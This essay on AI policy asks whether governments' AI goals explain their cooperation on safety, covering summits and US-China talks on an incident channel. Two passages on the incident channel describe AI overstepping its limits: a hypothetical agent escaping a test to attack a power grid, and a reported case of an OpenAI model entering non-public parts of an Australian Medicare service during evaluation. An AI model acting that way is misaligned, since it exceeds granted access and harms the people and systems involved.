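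The small model shows that this objection is serious. People who expect AI to be extraordinarily powerful tend to think that both the prize and the potential disaster are large. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might make the United States race also make a race extremely dangerous. Someone who drops those assumptions may lower L as well as V. If V falls from 100 to 30 and L from 50 to 15, then pV is 3 and rL is 1.5, so the government still cuts safety.

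However, V can fall without L falling too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any country escape nuclear retaliation, so even a very large lead wouldn't make it safe to invade a nuclear power. But he thinks AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. A government that agreed with him would have a smaller V and a large L, which is the best combination for safety cooperation. Outcome planning can produce the smaller V, but for officials to recognize a large L, they also need people who study frontier risks and can explain them. China's official discussion of those risks has slowly increased, according to Just Security, so a focus on use doesn't rule out learning about them.

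### Exports and standards

Countries that plan for specific uses of AI still compete, for example over exports and technical standards. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* describes three ways to understand winning in AI: military superiority, economic dominance through sales, and a sphere of influence in which other countries get access to AI in return for loyalty. The last two concern whose AI other countries use.

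Fudenberg and Koh's formal model gives reason to worry that firms will race even without a winner's prize. In it, two firms seek only ordinary profits, which rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's. When the risk of disaster is low, both race indefinitely. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says that commercial rivalry is already leading companies to cut corners on safety.

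Rival AI exporters usually compete for prizes that are smaller and easier to divide than victory in a race to a decisive weapon. A company with 40% of a market still makes money and can win back customers the next year, whereas a country that expects to lose such a race may not expect a second chance. Leicht thinks a world where both powers mainly sell AI might be the most stable of those he considers. Buyers may prefer products that have passed tests their own regulators accept, so rival exporters could gain from a common safety test.

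The reply is weaker when a government wants a sphere of influence. A government that sells AI to pull other countries away from its rival wants exclusive deals, and it may see a common safety test as another way for the rival to gain access to those countries. The reply is also weaker for standards that keep competitors out.

### Faster deployment, more accidents

Governments can create risk by spreading AI quickly, even if nobody is racing to build better models. If an AI agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a country that increases its use from one million to ten million tasks a day will have 1,000 serious mistakes a day instead of 100. Many organisations may also use the same model, so a single flaw could disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time.

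*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states will deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state doesn't deploy the technology until it has caught up. Lower hostility therefore helps, but it doesn't stop a government from hurrying for domestic reasons, such as an election or a target with a deadline.

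Deployment goals give officials some reason to care about safety when they target outcomes, but not when they target adoption. An official who has to reach 70% adoption by 2027 can succeed by installing untested systems, whereas one who has to reduce missed cancers will fail if the system misses them. Outcome goals only encourage officials to prevent failures that affect the chosen outcome, though, so a diagnostic tool could improve cancer detection and still leak patients' records.

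Smaller accidents can also be useful if people learn from them. A failure in one clinic is easier to study than a catastrophe, and countries that use similar systems would benefit from sharing accident reports. Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents might cause a public backlash that slows AI development. A backlash might reduce the risk, but it would also give governments a reason to keep accidents secret.

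### Military use is a deployment goal too

Armies also use AI, which is the strongest objection to a general claim about deployment. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that aims to make the American military an "AI-first" force. Its seven lead projects include work on drone swarms, AI agents that help plan and run battles, and general-purpose models for the Pentagon's three million staff. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models available within 30 days of public release.

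The strategy also tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, where a model's behaviour doesn't fully match what people want from it. In the small model's terms, Hegseth openly says that pV is greater than rL.

China's armed forces have published no comparable AI strategy. The closest equivalent is their doctrine of "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is meant to change how armies fight, as machines and computer networks did earlier. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. In its October 2025 recommendations for the current five-year plan, the Party's Central Committee called for faster work on unmanned and intelligent forces and on ways to counter them.

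Neither military needs the world's best model to meet these goals, so they count as deployment goals. They are still as competitive as any capability goal, because a faster targeting system is valuable mainly if the enemy's is slower. An army could also state its goal as an outcome, such as less time between spotting a target and hitting it, but that wouldn't make the benefits easy to share.

The best reply is to limit the argument to civilian goals and count military ones separately, as with exports. Rivals can still cooperate on narrow military risks, such as machines deciding to launch nuclear weapons, because neither gains from an accidental war. But a civilian plan doesn't lower V for the defence ministry. If generals expect AI to decide the next war, they will press for speed regardless of civilian commitments.

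### Does use create demand for stronger models?

Successful adoption could also lead back to a capability race. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A government that wants agents in most offices will therefore want better models, and the companies that sell those models can use the revenue to train stronger ones.

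A government can want better models without needing to be the first to have them. A tax office loses very little if it gets a more reliable model six months after a foreign tax office does. Many users also need reliability more than new abilities, and some of the work that makes a model reliable also makes it safer. This argument is weaker for companies, since a company that is six months behind may lose its customers.

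In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the size of the firms' profits does not affect the case for slowing down, because larger profits make a lead more tempting but also mean a disaster would destroy more. The case depends on how much faster profits grow when both firms race, compared with the risk of disaster. If racing at full speed raises profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half speed, both firms are better off slowing to the pace of safety when the yearly risk of disaster from racing is above 5%. If most customers were content with cheap, adequate models and racing raised profits by only 2% a year, slowing down would be better for both at any risk above 1%.

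## What states have agreed so far, and whether their goals explain it

If the theory is right, governments that demand the most capable models should cooperate less with other countries on safety than governments that mainly want AI put to use. There is little evidence to test this against, because governments have held AI safety summits only since 2023 and almost everything they have agreed to is voluntary.

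### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all signed. The declaration committed them to further talks but to no particular action.

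Ministers went further in Seoul in May 2024, when 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds, the levels of danger at which a frontier model would need special measures. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed, but China did not. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI and the UAE's G42, also promised to publish safety plans for their most advanced models.

That November the United States, Britain, the EU and seven other governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes so that their testing bodies could learn to measure models in compatible ways. China, India and the Gulf states were not among the founders. The members have since dropped "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

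The Paris summit of February 2025 broke the pattern. About 60 governments and organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government refused for nearly the opposite reason, because it thought the statement had too little on global governance and national security. A count of signatures would treat the two refusals as the same, although only the United States was rejecting safety rules.

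China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan that July. The plan is a proposal that other governments can support, so it doesn't count as an agreement.

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and focused it on what AI can do for people, especially in poorer countries. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, and this time the United States, Britain and China all joined. The American delegation still told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI.

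| Government | Main aim of its plans | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Founder of the network, 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Capability | Signed | Signed | Yes | Refused | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Capability, weakly | Signed | Signed | Yes | Refused | Signed |
| EU | Unclear, then deployment | Signed | Signed | Yes | Signed | Signed |
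| China | Deployment | Signed | Did not sign | No | Signed | Signed |
| India | Enabling, then deployment | Signed | Signed | No | Signed | Signed |

The New Delhi summit fits the theory, because it was about uses and drew in governments that had refused to sign in Seoul or Paris. But the content had changed too. Companies in New Delhi promised to publish data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. These promises are useful but have little to do with the shared danger thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul. The declaration was easy to sign partly because it required so little on frontier risks.

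### Washington and Beijing before Shenzhen

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have dealt with each other mostly outside these summits. Their diplomats and security officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no legal force, but both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it.

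Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce in Busan in October 2025, but not on AI safety. The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that the decision to start new safety talks was made at the same summit.

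The first of these talks took place in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American side, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also present. The agenda was mainly economic. China's commerce ministry described the AI talks as the first held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators were now handling a subject that diplomats and security officials had handled in Geneva.

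Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares them. In both, the two countries establish a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and agree to establish a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the forum a Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November". The Chinese government calls it an AI Dialogue and promises the next exchange "in November". The different names matter little if the officials involved know that they mean the same thing, but a misunderstanding could cause problems when one side sends an urgent warning.

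The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum at a later date on crisis communication between their armed forces. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the Chinese text "light on details".

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

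The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he also spoke of "major military actions", and then of not launching a "major military operation" without a human.

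These limits are very different. Suppose a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets. The attack would satisfy Bessent's last version because a human launched the operation, but it would violate his first because no human was involved in the individual decisions. The choice of wording matters in practice because drone swarms are one of the Pentagon's lead AI projects.

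Xinhua's Chinese-language readout of the meeting does not mention the guardrails or military decisions. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump lists "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, after farm products and energy. The readout presents these as separate remarks by each leader. It does record agreement on an action plan for a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", but the two governments still have to write the plan.

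Xi's call for human control covers military AI in principle, so the readout doesn't contradict Bessent, but the evidence for a military agreement is much weaker than the evidence for the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments published in nearly the same words. In February 2026, at a separate summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present backed a declaration on its responsible use, but neither the United States nor China did. An agreement between them nine months later would be a considerable change, and Beijing would have had good reason to mention it.

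| Item | American account | Chinese account | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November | A published date or result |
| Incident channel | Agreed; prompt alerts about serious incidents | Agreed | Staff, threshold, follow-up |
| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent expected it | Not in the September summary | Any sign that it has begun |
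| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | Not in the readout | A definition |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Only a general call for human control | A text and its scope |

None of the five items in the table is legally binding, and neither country has ratified an AI treaty with the other. The closest thing to a binding international agreement is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it, but signing alone doesn't oblige them to carry it out. The convention mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

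It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and there seem to be no public reports of a separate session since. Officials may be counting the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the dialogue, because Bessent had said a week earlier that the meeting would advance it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If so, the exchange of testing methods he expected would have had to fit into a meeting that also covered tariffs, farm goods and the Strait of Hormuz.

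### How an incident channel would have to work

The incident channel is the most concrete result of 2026, but the two governments have published very little about it. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026) had noted the same gaps in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

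Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from before the agreement, suggests what the channel might be for. It lists three possible triggers: an autonomous AI system that malfunctions, the theft of a frontier model's weights by a group that then spreads them around the world, and a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. It argues that the existing links, such as the hotline between the two capitals and the telephone line between the defence ministries, fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience.

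Under the third trigger, for example, Chinese engineers might notice an attack on a regional power grid coming from servers in Virginia. They couldn't tell whether the American government ordered it, criminals did, or an AI agent escaped from a test. An alert from Washington within the hour could prevent retaliation, but first an American company has to notice that its agent has escaped and tell the government, and an official has to decide that the case is serious enough. The bilateral channel covers only the last step, in which somebody in Beijing has to answer, understand the message and believe it.

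Company reporting may be the slowest part of the channel. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. If a similar breach had happened in a Chinese ministry and been reported as late, a hotline would have been of little use for three months. The American task force on AI has a committee on incident reporting, and its rules could matter more to the channel than anything Trump and Xi agreed.

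Sending an alert also has political drawbacks. The government admits that a company in its country lost control of something, and gives its rival clues about what that company's models can do. The receiving government has to decide whether the message is a warning or an excuse. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for notification and response, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack, EconoTimes reports. Chan, the Brookings specialist on China, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

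A hotline can exist for years before the countries using it agree on its rules. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other at once of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Their trigger was also far easier to define, since few people would dispute whether a warhead had exploded. Links between the American and Chinese armed forces have a poor record in crises. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

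### Cooperation under an unchanged American goal

Washington did all this while still talking about staying ahead in AI. In June, three months before he led the American side in New York, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). When Trump and Xi agreed on the channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

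The simple form of the theory can't explain this record, because American behaviour changed twice while the goal stayed the same. American officials have wanted to lead at the frontier since before Bletchley, under both Biden and Trump. Over the same period, the American government helped found the network of safety institutes, refused to sign in Paris, and then set up a dialogue and an incident channel with its main rival.

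A weaker form of the theory fits the record better. A government's goal may limit how far cooperation can go, even if it doesn't decide when cooperation happens. Safety measures can be ranked by how much a government gives up, from talking to signing a statement, sharing information, and accepting a limit on its own conduct. The American and Chinese governments have talked, issued statements, and promised to share information. The only reported limit is the one on military decisions, which is also the least documented item, and nothing they have agreed to would slow the development of any model.

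Bessent similarly says the military agreement has "nothing to do with competition", because neither side wants a machine to start a major operation. In the earlier model, a government cuts safety if pV > rL. An alert channel reduces the harm from an accident (L) but does not change the value of leading (V), so even a government that values leading very highly can accept one.

The channel could also slightly increase a government's incentive to cut safety. Suppose p and r are both 0.1 and V is 45, so the expected gain from cutting safety is 4.5. With L at 50, the expected loss is 5 and the government stays careful, but if the channel lowered L to 40, the expected loss would be 4 and the government would cut safety. These numbers are invented, and the effect is probably small. A hotline that prevented one mistaken retaliation would also justify a good deal of extra haste. Still, this possibility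 is a reason not to assume that every agreement on incidents will slow development.

### Other reasons for cooperation in 2026

The most obvious rival explanation is that AI became more frightening. Lawder reported from Beijing in May that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious software vulnerabilities, which led banks and other companies to make urgent repairs. Over the summer Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. By September, according to ChinaTechNews, prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter rules for weeks.

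What the two governments agreed on changed with the news. In May they discussed how to stop criminals and terrorists from exploiting powerful models, a concern Mythos had raised. In September, after a summer of worry about incidents, they added a channel for handling them. The timing suggests that the news influenced the agenda, but proposals for such a channel already existed, and summit planners often look for a ready-made idea. The summer's incidents can explain at most what the governments discussed later, since they had already decided to start talking in May.

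Trade bargaining is the second possible explanation, and it fits the setting well. The same officials handled AI and tariffs and announced the results together. The September package included a promise to work on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods on each side, a two-month extension of the trade truce and Chinese purchases of American coal. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) shows Bessent presenting the AI dialogue in the same speech as two new boards, one for trade and one for investment.

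If China saw cooperation on AI safety mainly as something to trade, though, it had a good opportunity to stop cooperating. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing objected. Beijing had responded to American arms sales to Taiwan in July 2024 by suspending talks on nuclear arms control. This time Xi asked for more coordination on AI. He may have valued the talks for their own sake, or he may have wanted to protect the truce.

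The leaders' own politics is harder to separate from trade. Trump and Xi have met three times this year and expect to meet again in Miami in December, and Bessent says the two countries' leaders have never met so often in one year. Leaders need something to announce at summits, and an AI dialogue is easy to agree to, sounds responsible and offends few voters. Biden and Xi also used summits for the 2024 agreements, arranging the Geneva talks at one and issuing the nuclear statement at another.

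When Trump and Xi met in Busan, they had a trade truce to announce but agreed on nothing about AI safety. The American goal was the same then as in 2026, so that goal, a summit and a trade deal were not enough to produce a safety agreement. The evidence of what the newest models could do to computer systems had clearly changed by the following May. This supports the danger explanation over the other two, but it is a single comparison, and other things also changed in those months.

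### Did a narrowing gap help?

In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent says the two countries can have these discussions because "we are in the lead". Lawder reports a slightly different version, in which the American lead is the reason Beijing is interested in guardrails. The first version is about what makes talks acceptable to Washington, while the second is about Chinese motives, which an American treasury secretary isn't well placed to know. Bessent also had a political reason to cite the lead, because critics at home might see the talks as a concession.

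Cooperation advanced between May and September, although by September Chinese open models were only about half a year behind the best American ones, whereas if Bessent is right, a closer race should make cooperation harder. Berkowitz reads the September pact as acknowledging that the Chinese are serious competition. A narrower gap could also help by giving Washington a reason to care how Chinese laboratories test their models, a reason it lacked when those models were too weak to break into American networks. The former officials whom Chow interviewed say Washington would also learn something from the talks about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

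The two explanations also imply different outcomes if China caught up completely. On Bessent's account, the talks would end because Washington would no longer have a lead to negotiate from. If shared danger is the reason for the talks, they would become more important. Formal work on pacts between a leader and a follower suggests that the size of the gap matters, but nobody has measured the gap between the two countries well enough to say which side of the threshold they are on.

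### The other governments

The United States, which has the clearest capability goal, and China, which has the clearest deployment goal, each signed three of the four summit declarations in the first table, though each missed a different one. Britain also signed three, while the EU and India signed all four.

Whether states' goals seem to explain what they agreed to depends on the event. In Paris, the two governments that refused to sign were the two with capability goals, as the theory predicts. The network of institutes shows the opposite pattern, since the United States and Britain founded it and China and India did not. Everyone signed in New Delhi, so that summit can't show whether the two kinds of goal lead to different choices.

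The EU has accepted the most binding limits, through the AI Act's rules for the largest models. Its plans are mostly about inputs and adoption, which loosely fits the theory. But the Commission proposed the law in 2021, years before its current plans, and the EU regulates many technologies in which it has no wish to lead. The law also mainly affects American and Chinese companies, which makes strict rules easier for European governments to accept.

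Britain fits the theory worst, because it aims only weakly for the most capable models yet has the largest safety institute. India's diplomacy fits the theory, because its plan focuses on specific uses and it hosted the summit with the widest agreement, but its tiny spending on safety does not.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and neither aims to build the world's best models. This fits the theory, but both countries also need American permission to import advanced chips in large numbers, which gives them good reason to appear responsible to Washington. They may have signed more to secure chips than because of their plans for AI.

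### What so few cases can show

A pattern among so few governments could prove little. Two of the five in the table refused to sign in Paris. There are ten ways to choose two governments out of five, so if the refusals had nothing to do with goals, they would still fall on the United States and Britain one time in ten. Adding the Gulf states as a sixth case that signed lowers the chance to one in 15, or about 7%. Researchers usually want less than 5% before they take a pattern seriously, so even a perfect match between capability goals and refusals would fall short if two of the six cases had such goals.

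Even these odds are too generous. They assume that each government decides alone, but the British government knew that Washington would object in Paris and had many other interests at stake with a new American administration. They also depend on counting "an AI maker, not an AI taker" as a capability goal, which is doubtful. If a coder decided otherwise, the Paris result would become one match and one exception. And a researcher who can choose among Paris, Seoul, New Delhi and the network will find a suitable pattern in one of them.

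A better test would follow one government that changed its goal while little else changed, and Britain comes closest. Between the Bletchley summit and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration, ministers shifted their focus from AI governance to building up domestic AI companies. In February 2025 they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. This sequence fits the theory, but Britain also changed its governing party in July 2024, and the United States changed its president six months later. The new goal is therefore only one of several possible causes of the change in British policy.
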